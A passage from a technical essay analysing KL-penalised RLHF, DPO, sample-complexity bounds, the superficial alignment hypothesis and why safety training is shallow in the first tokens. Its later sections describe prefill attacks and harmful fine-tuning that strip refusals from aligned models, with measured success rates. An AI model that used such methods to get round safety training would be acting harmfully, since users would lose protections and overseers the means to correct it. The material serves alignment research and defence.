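where $p^*$ is the success rate at the optimum. With $k = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a prompt on which the optimum succeeds 10% of the time has an effective $\beta$ of 0.17. At a success rate of 90% it is 125, so the model barely moves from the reference. This goes some way toward fixing the problem of anchoring good and bad behaviours alike, though only for behaviour that a reward can check.

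The likelihood also differs from one in ordinary statistics. In the rating example, the scatter of the ratings around their mean can show that the assumed noise is wrong. There is no such check on $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is a likelihood only because Korbak and colleagues define it as one. Human comparisons are real data, but the developer uses them earlier, to fit the reward model. If the developer then multiplies the reward by ten, the "evidence" becomes ten times stronger even though no new data has been added.

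Hubinger and colleagues suggest narrowing this gap by asking people for the probability that a response has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. That works for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a cat appears in a picture. A reward for beauty is harder to interpret, because a high score could come from a picture of a more beautiful world or from one aimed at a particular rater's taste.

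They also doubt that the formal result holds for implicit anchors such as stopping early, although they suspect the difference matters little in practice.

### Outputs, prompts and weights

A response with zero probability under the reference model has zero probability at the optimum, however large its finite reward. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that real language models rarely assign exact zeros but can make whole responses astronomically unlikely. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1%, has a probability of $10^{-400}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra point of reward multiplies that by about 22,000, which is nowhere near enough. (Ridge regression has no such barrier. With enough data it can move a coefficient to any value.)

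The penalty also discourages new behaviour far more than it preserves old behaviour. Removing a behaviour that the reference model shows 10% of the time, while keeping the relative proportions of everything else, gives a divergence of about 0.1. Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 10% gives a divergence of about 1.06, ten times as much. The divergence is an average over the trained model's responses, so a response it no longer produces contributes nothing.

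The objective also averages over prompts, but developers compute the reward and the penalty only on the prompts they sample. The objective contains neither term for any other prompt, so the formula for $\pi^*$ does not apply there. The model's behavior on those other prompts depends on how the weight changes made on the training prompts affect it.

Ridge regression penalises changes in the weights, whereas the KL penalty applies to outputs. For small changes in the weights, KL divergence is roughly a quadratic function of the change, so the penalty works like a ridge penalty with a different strength in each direction. The strength is zero in any direction that leaves outputs on the sampled prompts unchanged. In the earlier example of rude requests about weapons, a ridge penalty holds the difference between the two coefficients at its starting value, but a KL penalty measured on the same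 requests does not restrain it.

Working with outputs also means that, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces the target $\pi^*$ exactly. In that case, training can at best find a close approximation.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO aims at the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derive its loss from the equation for the reward used in the proof above. With $s(y)$ again standing for the log ratio of trained to reference probability, that equation reads

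$$r(y) = \beta\, s(y) + \beta \log Z.$$

The DPO derivation assumes that labellers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$. The term with $Z$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels and leaves $\sigma(\beta[s(y_1) - s(y_2)])$. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with $y_1$ as the preferred response and $y_2$ as the rejected one. Minimising it fits a reward to the comparisons, and the resulting model is already the anchored optimum for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a reward of this form can match any reward up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant affects neither preferences nor the optimum.

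In the running example, labellers prefer the wanted behaviour 73% of the time, which is $\sigma(1)$. At $\beta = 0.5$, DPO fits this by making $s$ 2 larger for the wanted behaviour than for the alternative, which raises the wanted behaviour's share from 10% to 45%, as before. Adding more comparisons with the same 73% preference rate doesn't change that share.

If the labellers were unanimous, the loss would keep falling as the difference in $s$ grew, whatever the value of $\beta$, because no finite reward gap gives a preference probability of 100%. The anchor would then set no stopping point, and only the length of training would limit how far the model moves. Zhao describes a variant, IPO, that avoids this by giving the difference a finite target.

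The equivalence also holds only if the comparisons cover the possible responses. Each term of the DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of two responses, so training can make both less likely as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to responses that no labeller compared. An explicit KL penalty on the model's own samples would penalize that shift, but the DPO loss does not.

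## How much data does the anchor save?

Human comparisons are noisy and limited in number, so a developer can only estimate the anchored optimum. The sample complexity of a method is the number of observations it needs to come within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value with high probability. Several recent theorems show that a KL penalty lowers the sample complexity of learning from feedback, sometimes by a large factor. But the tolerance in these theorems applies to the penalised objective, and a model can come very close to the best value of that objective and still behave badly.

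### Why the penalty speeds up learning

Suppose a model has two possible responses to a prompt, and a developer estimates the difference in their rewards from $n$ comparisons by labellers. The error in this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring constants. Without a penalty, the best model always gives the better response. If the true difference is much larger than the error, the developer will almost certainly identify that response. If the difference is about the same size as the error, the developer will often pick the wrong response and lose the whole difference in reward. The worst-case loss is therefore about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

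With a penalty, the best model mixes the two responses, and a small error in the estimate changes the mixture slightly instead of flipping it. The objective is curved around its maximum, like the top of a smooth hill, where a small step sideways costs very little height. We can calculate the cost from the identity in the previous section, by which any model falls short of the optimum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from it. If the estimated difference in reward is off by $\delta$, the log odds between the responses are off by $\delta/\beta$, and for small errors the loss is about

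$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{2\beta},$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of the responses at the optimum. Since $\delta^2$ is about $1/n$, the loss is about $1/(\beta n)$. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ now takes about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons, and halving it only doubles the data.

In the previous section's running example, where the wanted behaviour starts at 10% and $\beta = 0.5$, the estimated reward difference after 100 comparisons is typically off by 0.23, which lowers the objective by about 0.013. With 10,000 comparisons, the error is a tenth as large, and the drop in the objective is a hundredth as large, about 0.00013.

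The calculation works only while $\delta$ is smaller than about $\beta$. Larger errors can flip the mixture almost completely, and then the loss is proportional to the error, as it is without a penalty. So the penalty speeds up learning only for tolerances below $\beta$.

### Bounds for human comparisons

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that the faster rate holds for preference feedback. Earlier analyses had arrived at $1/\varepsilon^2$ with or without the penalty, because they made no use of the curvature. Zhao and colleagues write the penalty in terms of $\eta$, which is $1/\beta$. In terms of $\beta$, their lower bound says that every algorithm needs, on some problems, at least a constant times

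$$\min\left(\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\; \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

comparisons, for $\beta$ below 1/4 and $\varepsilon$ below 1/256. Here $N$ is the number of reward functions it takes to approximate every candidate reward to within $\varepsilon$, so $\log N$ measures how much there is to learn.

Their upper bound comes from an algorithm that collects data in two rounds. The developer first gathers comparisons of the reference model's own responses, fits a reward to them and computes the anchored optimum for that reward. The resulting intermediate model then supplies responses for a second round, and the developer refits the reward to all the data. Constants aside, the two rounds together need about

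$$e^{B} \log N \left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2} + \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)$$

comparisons, where $B$ is the largest possible reward and $D^2$ is a coverage coefficient. The second term in the brackets matches the lower bound. The first is the cost of the first round, which stays almost the same however small the tolerance.

The coverage coefficient, $D^2$, measures how well the reference model's outputs let us judge responses it rarely gives. It is the largest possible ratio of two candidate reward functions' squared disagreement about one response to their average squared disagreement about responses sampled from the reference model. (For preference data, a constant difference across all responses to a prompt doesn't count, since comparisons can't reveal it.) For example, two candidates might differ by 1 on a single response, which the reference model gives one time in a million, and agree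 about everything else. Their average squared disagreement is then about one in a million, and $D^2$ is at least 250,000. Comparing typical outputs would hardly ever show which candidate is right. But if the reward depends on only $d$ features of a response, such as its length or politeness, comparisons of common responses also carry information about rare ones, and $D^2$ can be as low as about $d$ with a suitable reference model.

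The factor $e^B$ is about 2.7 when rewards differ by at most 1 and about 22,000 when they differ by up to 10. It appears because nearly all labellers choose a response that is far better, so their votes give little information about how much better it is. Zhao and colleagues note that the same factor is common in other analyses of preference feedback.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later proved the same rate for a simpler method, in which the developer uses the current best estimate of the reward without adding a bonus for trying uncertain responses. Without a penalty, the model might settle on one response and never try the others. But when rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible anchored optimum keeps each response's probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its probability under the reference model, so the model keeps trying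 alternatives. The same factor multiplies the paper's bound on the total loss during learning. It is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the guarantee is much looser when the anchor is weak.

### A sharper result for sequences of decisions

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, published in November, gives the corresponding result for decisions that unfold over many steps. At each step an agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. Up to logarithmic factors, learning a model within $\varepsilon$ of the anchored optimum takes

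$$\frac{K H^3}{\varepsilon \,\max(\varepsilon, \beta)}$$

samples, plus a minimum of about $KH$. $K$ is the number of combinations of state and action. $H$ is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. It equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the horizon is 10. A sample is one observation of which state follows a given state and action. Liu also proves that, unless the tolerance is very loose, no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer samples, even if it chooses each one in light of those before.

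Without a penalty, the number of samples needed is $KH^3/\varepsilon^2$, so the penalty reduces the data needed by a factor of $\beta/\varepsilon$ when $\beta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the anchored problem needs a hundredth as many samples when $\beta = 1$, a tenth as many when $\beta = 0.1$, and no fewer when $\beta$ is 0.01 or below. Liu's simulations on a small problem with a horizon of 40 show both regimes. The worst-case error was at first inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, then to the sample size itself once there were more than about $H^3/\beta^2$ samples for each combination.

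The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and has to learn how states follow one another. Learning from human feedback is nearly the opposite problem. When a model writes text, the next state is always the old text plus the token it just wrote, but the model has to learn how people will judge the result. Liu's formula therefore applies to human feedback only by analogy, though for $H = 1$ it depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ in the same way as the lower bound that Zhao and colleagues proved for comparisons.

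### Close to which target?

In all these results, $\varepsilon$ measures the distance to the anchored optimum, not to the behaviour the developer wants. In the running example, that optimum still misbehaves 55% of the time.

The penalised objective also understates how far off the behaviour is. After 100 comparisons, the share of wanted behaviour is typically off by 11 percentage points, yet the objective is only 0.013 below its maximum, because near the optimum the change in the penalty almost cancels any change in reward. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves bounds that are consistent with this and also cover a single reference model. The error falls as $1/n$ on the penalised objective but only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ on plain reward. In the example, a hundred times as many comparisons make the objective's shortfall a hundred times smaller but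 the error in behaviour only ten times smaller.

Liu shows that a developer cannot keep the faster rate while setting $\beta$ low enough to make the anchored optimum nearly the unanchored one. With a uniform reference model and $A$ possible actions, the two optima differ in value by at most $\beta H \log A$. Using this bound to guarantee a difference of at most $\varepsilon$ requires $\beta$ to be about $\varepsilon/(H \log A)$, which is normally far below $\varepsilon$. The number of samples is then $KH^3/\varepsilon^2$, the same as without a penalty.

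At the other extreme, a very strong anchor removes the need for data. Liu proves that the reference model is never more than $H^3/(8\beta)$ below the anchored optimum, so for large enough $\beta$ it already meets any given tolerance. In the running example, raising $\beta$ to 10 gives an optimum that shows the wanted behaviour 10.9% of the time. The reference model without further training shows it 10% of the time and is within 0.005 of the best value of the objective, so by this measure it is already aligned without any comparison data.

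How much data the anchor can save therefore depends on how far the behaviour has to move. If the developer wants a behaviour 99% of the time, $\beta$ has to be about 0.15 when the reference model shows it 10% of the time, and about 0.054 when the reference model shows it one time in a million. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, dividing $\beta$ by $\varepsilon$ gives a saving of about 15 times for the common behaviour and about 5 times for the rare one. The anchor saves least on behaviour that the reference model rarely shows, which is often the behaviour alignment training is meant to produce.

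The anchor saves far more data on behaviour that nobody wanted to change. Suppose two phrasings are equally good and equally common, but 100 comparisons happen to favour one by 0.2 units of reward, a typical error for that many. The model would use the favoured phrasing 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, and practically always at $\beta = 0.01$. Keeping the accidental shift as small at $\beta = 0.01$ would take about 250,000 comparisons. A base model has many such habits, from grammar to word choice, so most of the data the anchor saves is probably data the model would otherwise need to relearn them.

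### Finding good behaviour

Training has to find good responses before anyone can judge them, and this cost also depends on the reference model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study it with a different coverage coefficient,

$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

the largest factor by which the anchored optimum raises the probability of any response. Informally, it is the number of responses one must draw from the reference model before a very good one turns up by chance. If training takes a behaviour from 10% to nearly 100%, $C$ is about 10, and if it starts from one in a million, $C$ is about a million.

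Foster and colleagues separately count how many responses somebody has to score and how many the computer has to generate. They prove that poor coverage raises the second number but doesn't necessarily raise the first. If the reference model almost never gives the one excellent response, an algorithm can either draw about $C$ responses until it appears or search blindly through possible settings of the weights, which takes time exponential in the number of weights. An anchor limits the number of draws, since $C$ can never exceed $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. But it does so only by ruling out optima that depend heavily on very rare responses.

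Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses more computation to reduce the feedback it needs. It generates many responses from the reference model and requests scores only for pairs that differ in a way earlier pairs did not. For tolerances below $\beta$ and rewards up to 1, it needs roughly $d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ scores regardless of coverage, where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, but the number of responses it generates is proportional to $C$. Standard online versions of DPO don't search this way, and on some problems poor coverage also increases the number of scores they need. These proofs apply to a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features, roughly like training just the last layer of a network.

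A good base model can make alignment easy even without a penalty, because the wanted behaviour is already common in its outputs and takes little search to find. This saving is separate from the data that the penalty saves, but experiments on language models have mostly measured the two together.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align it.

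They tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from online forums and how-to articles, and the team wrote 200 of the responses themselves. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The judges also tended to prefer the model's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which had the same base model and 52 times as many training examples. In experiments with a smaller model, using better and more varied examples helped, but simply adding more examples did not.

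The results on safety were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the model refusing all or part of a request. It answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. Thirty prompts are too few for precise percentages, but the failures are the kind one would expect if the training generalized narrowly. The model had learned to refuse some openly bad requests but often missed disguised ones.

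Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that judges' preferences had made a thousand examples look more effective than they were. They trained Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions to GSM8K maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version in fewer than 1% of cases. A judge that rewards a conversational style can evidently overlook wrong answers, although on questions that require combining several facts, accuracy and preference both favoured the version trained for the task.

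They also fine-tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They argue that the hypothesis therefore describes how models learn style well, but is a poor description of how they learn skills.

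### Counting the bits

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a small amount of training and what counts as good performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make both explicit by measuring the length of the shortest program that brings a pretrained model to a given score, not counting the model itself. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes a short program enough to perform well on many hard tasks.

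Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so they build programs of three kinds and record the best score at each length.

- *Data programs* contain training examples in compressed form. The program unpacks the examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- *Parametric programs* contain the finished weights of an adapter, which the program attaches to the model.
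- *Inference-control programs* contain a compressed prompt with instructions or examples, and leave the weights alone.

The compression uses the pretrained model's predictions, so text that the model assigns high probability takes few bits. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

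The models needed much longer programs to reach their peak scores. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with 151 kilobytes, and even the largest programs did not improve on that substantially. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions in ways a computer can check, all three models needed a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores. SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, did not level off on GSM8K until its program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. That is about 16 bits per weight, so the program amounts to a complete new set of weights.

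This largely reconciles the two sides. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that reaching a high enough score on a task may take any amount of information, so slow progress toward the peak doesn't contradict quick progress to a respectable level. The reply is fair, but it weakens the hypothesis, because whether alignment counts as superficial now depends on the score required. A developer who needs a model to refuse dangerous requests nearly every time needs a score near the peak.

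A short program can also take a lot of data to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the procedure that produced it. An adapter trained on a large dataset may take up few bits, and a good prompt may have been chosen from many candidates. The sample-complexity theorems address the separate question of how many human judgements it takes to find the program.

To see what pretraining contributes, the team ran the same methods on models with random weights. Olmo3-7B's best score on GSM8K was 1.1% from random weights, compared with 67.6% from pretrained weights. On IFEval, it was 26.6% compared with 68.5%. Starting from a pretrained model therefore matters a great deal, but the comparison removes everything the model learned in pretraining, so it can't show how much data a developer saves by also keeping the model close to the pretrained one.

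Training after pretraining made the programs much shorter. With the finished versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly affected the score, because the models already performed well with almost no help. Some of this may come from direct training on these tasks, since both developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval.

### Alignment in the last layer

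A language model's final layer is a linear map that turns its internal activity into a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define superficial knowledge as whatever retraining that layer alone can capture. They froze the rest of a Llama-2 base model, trained its final layer to imitate the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-chat, the aligned version of the same model, and compared the result with both models.

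| Test | Base, 7B | Base with new last layer, 7B | Chat, 7B | Base, 13B | Base with new last layer, 13B | Chat, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harm score on harmful requests (AdvBench; lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

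The new last layer recovered all of the measured safety gains, and did the same on a separate test of toxic language. By Chen and colleagues' averages, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. They conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety but not for tasks that require reasoning. In one of their examples, the model with the new layer set out a shopping problem in the same steps as the chat model and multiplied correctly, but got the final sum wrong.

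Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that singling out the last layer is arbitrary. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the programs were long and scored lower than other methods did at the same length. The layer has so many weights that a change confined to it can still contain a lot of information, while a prompt of a few hundred bytes can influence every layer. In their view, such a test shows where a change can be stored, not how much information it contains. That seems right, and it applies to the safety result as well as the maths.

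Chen and colleagues also don't show that safety takes little data, because their last layer learned from the outputs of Llama-2-chat, which Meta had already aligned using extensive human feedback. When they trained the base models on the 1,000 LIMA examples instead, the harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63 for the smaller model and from 4.34 to 4.61 for the larger. The training had presumably made the models more willing to answer all kinds of questions, including harmful ones, and the 13 examples of caution in the set were not enough to prevent this. A prompt with a few well-chosen examples gave much lower scores, 1.29 and 1.23. So a very small addition can make these models refuse openly harmful requests, if it targets refusal.

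### Skills and values

Most of these experiments measure skills and instruction following, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues are careful to describe their models as "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned". A maths problem has a right answer, and a base model trained on thousands of worked solutions may only need a signal to produce one. Even if 545 bytes can supply that signal, they may not be enough to make a model honest when a lie would earn more reward, or cautious in a situation its training never covered.

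The tests of harmful requests come closer to measuring values, but they check only whether a model responds safely to requests whose intent is usually obvious. A model could pass by recognising a type of request and giving a standard refusal. To measure how much data a disposition takes, researchers would have to vary the amount of alignment data and test the model in situations unlike those in the data, where a change of style alone could not produce the right answers. LIMA's ten malicious prompts are a very small version of such a test, and the model trained on 13 examples failed four of them.

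## Does safety training change only the first few words?

Nearly all standard refusals begin the same way, so safety training might change the probabilities of only the first few words and leave the rest as they were in the base model. Researchers test whether real models are shallow in tokens in this sense by comparing a trained model with its base at each token of a response.

### Splitting the divergence by token

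A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the KL divergence splits up in the same way:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token after the same text, averaged over the texts the trained model writes.

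In the earlier example, training raised a model's refusals from 20% to 90%, at a divergence of about 1.15. If the model's first token determines whether it refuses, and after either first token it continues exactly as the reference model would, then the first term is 1.15 and every later term is zero.

The size of the terms depends on which text is used to compare the two models. A KL penalty uses the trained model's own responses. Researchers often use a fixed text instead, such as a harmful answer from another model, to see how the trained model would continue text it rarely writes itself. Such text adds little to the penalty because it is rare. If the trained model starts a harmful answer once in a thousand responses, a divergence of 5 after that start adds only 0.005 to the total.

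### The opening of a refusal

The best-known evidence comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of harm, and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The aligned Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and an aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

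The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Qi and colleagues then supplied the first words of a refusal and let the base models continue. With the most effective opening, "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, about as low as the aligned models' 0% and 2.1%. Even the least effective openings lowered them to 16.4% and 14.1%. The base models had evidently learned in pretraining that text that starts with a refusal seldom goes on to help.

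So a change to the opening words would be enough to make these models look safe. To test whether alignment training had mainly changed those words, the team collected harmful answers to the same 330 instructions from another model and compared each aligned model's predictions with its base model's at each token of those answers. In both families, the predictions diverged much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. When given the start of a harmful answer to continue, the aligned Llama model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases after five tokens and in 57.0% after forty.

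Qi and colleagues describe the early tokens as taking most of the KL "budget" of safety training. But they took their measurements on harmful answers that the aligned models almost never write, so these are not strictly the terms that a KL penalty adds up. Safety training also had some effect on later tokens. After forty tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama model still responded safely in 43% of cases.

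Fine-tuning the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples changed its predictions most at the same early tokens, and six gradient steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a related test, ordinary fine-tuning on such examples raised the rate to 88.9%, but adding a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens, and a much weaker one on later tokens, limited it to 4.6%. This penalty is also an anchor, and it protected the refusals because its reference was the aligned model instead of the base model.

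The penalty protected the models with little loss of performance when people fine-tuned them for harmless purposes. Training the aligned Llama model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it, while the penalty lowered its summary score from 51.7 to 50.1. On grade-school maths, the penalty lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% but made no real difference to Gemma's.

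### Why later tokens get so little training

Suppose a base model, given a dangerous request, opens with a refusal 20% of the time and with compliance 80% of the time. A response that opens with a refusal is always harmless. After a compliant opening, the model breaks off and refuses 2% of the time and gives a harmful answer the other 98%. The probability of harm is therefore 78.4% before the first token, and either 0 or 98% after the opening.

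In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves that the training signal at each token depends on such changes. The gradient at a token equals the covariance between the expected harm after the model chooses that token and the score function, the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. In the example, the gradient on the log odds between the two openings is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.98$, or about 0.157. After a refusal, no choice of words changes the expected harm, so the gradient there is exactly zero. Young calls the point where the harm is decided the harm horizon, and defines a position's harm information as its influence on the final harm. When training reaches equilibrium, the KL divergence at each position tracks its harm information.

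Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well one optimises them. This follows for tokens past the horizon, but a compliant opening doesn't always determine whether the response is harmful. In the example, the model can still recover, and the gradient on the log odds of recovering is weak but not zero. It is $0.8 \times 0.02 \times 0.98$, or about 0.016, which is a tenth of the gradient on the opening.

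In ordinary preference data, the early part of a response may also be enough to predict which response is preferred. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the later part of every response in several datasets and trained reward models on what was left. On one dataset, a reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response picked the preferred response on a standard benchmark 76.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% for one trained on full responses and 69.9% for one trained on the first quarter. In one of their examples, a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, the first sentence already gives the right or the wrong answer. They also found that a DPO model differed most from its reference model in the early tokens. But a good opening could predict a good ending without causing it, so these results don't show that labellers ignored the rest. They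 also warn that training on shortened responses may improve scores while moving a model further from what people value.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use a reward, so its shallowness needs another explanation. When a model is trained on an example refusal, the upward push on each token's final-layer score equals one minus the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, and one with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. If the base model already gives high probability to the rest of a refusal once it has begun, most of the learning will happen in the first few tokens.

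*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proves that a limited amount of gradient descent leaves the probabilities of tokens after the first few close to the base model's. The proof assumes that, after the first few tokens of either a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model predicts the rest almost with certainty. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. DPO's loss also lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and for the same reason it does so mainly through the opening tokens.

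The assumption holds only loosely. The paper measured next-token probabilities along refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions, using the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push from training is still half its maximum and the theorem's bound rules out very little. The paper argues that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, because the same thing can be said in many ways. The average probably combines tokens that are nearly certain with tokens where several wordings would do. If so, supervised training does change later tokens, but it mainly affects the wording of a refusal that has already begun.

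Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a third account in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that gradients weaken along a response because later tokens depend on longer stretches of text, while early tokens affect every prediction after them, so safety training ends before the later tokens are fully trained. On harmful instructions, they found that the divergence between an aligned Llama model and its base fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later on. This drop is consistent with all three accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

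Their main indicator of unfinished learning is a set of "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most of these were punctuation, formatting and common words. The indicator is hard to interpret because training did change these tokens' probabilities, by lowering them. Any two models that make different predictions must also have some such tokens, since each model's probabilities sum to one.

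A more informative test penalised these tokens while the model was writing. After the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model went on to harmful content 47.5% of the time without the penalty and 0.2% with it. Most other benchmark scores moved by only one or two points. The penalty grows with the gap between the two models' scores, so it exaggerates a change that training had already made. This suggests that training had moved the later tokens in a useful direction, but not far enough.

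### What the anchor adds

The formula for the anchored optimum shows where a KL penalty allows change. For any partial response, let $V$ be the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the ways in which the reference model would complete it. Adding up the optimum's probabilities for all responses that share the same beginning gives

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; \frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}.$$

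The optimum raises the probability of tokens that make a high reward more likely and lowers that of tokens that make it less likely. Once every continuation would earn the same reward, $V$ no longer changes and the ratio is 1. From then on, the anchored optimum is identical to the reference model for every positive $\beta$.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained models that begin each response with a short assessment of what the user wants, followed by a decision to comply or refuse that settles the outcome. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the decision is right and whether some reply follows it. This training raised the average share of safe replies in multi-turn attacks from 66% to 90% for a Llama model and from 72% to 93% for a Qwen model, though both also refused more harmless requests.

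The trained models diverged from their versions before this training throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterward. The divergence moved with the decision point, as the formula predicts. Models trained only on the tokens up to the decision still became more robust, because the reply depends on the preceding decision.

The result changes if the reward still depends on what the model does after a bad opening. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a harmless response gets a reward of 1, a harmful one gets 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. After a compliant opening, the reference model recovers 2% of the time and the anchored optimum recovers 99.8% of the time. The optimum keeps the compliant opening in about 7% of its responses, because recovery makes that opening almost harmless. The anchored objective, solved exactly, therefore gives a deep result in this example.

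Training may never teach the model to recover after a compliant opening. At the start, such recoveries make up 1.6% of all responses, so training has some to reward. But the training signal for refusing from the first word is ten times stronger, and as the model learns to do that, compliant openings become rare in its samples. If training simply follows the reward gradient on these two choices, the recovery rate after a compliant opening rises only from 2% to just under 3% by the time compliant openings have fallen to one in 4,500 responses. Fewer than one response in 100,000 then contains a recovery that training could reward.

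This barely lowers the anchored objective. A model that still recovers only 2% of the time but chooses its openings as well as possible scores about 0.008 below the best value. Almost all of the lost safety is in situations that the trained model hardly ever creates for itself, but that a user who can write the opening of the response can create at will.

Removing the penalty would not fix this, because a model that always refuses from the first word already earns the full reward and gains no more by learning to recover from a harmful opening. Once the reward is settled, the probabilities of later tokens don't affect the unpenalised objective, so training leaves them roughly where they were unless other changes to the weights shift them. Adding a penalty actively pulls them toward the reference model.

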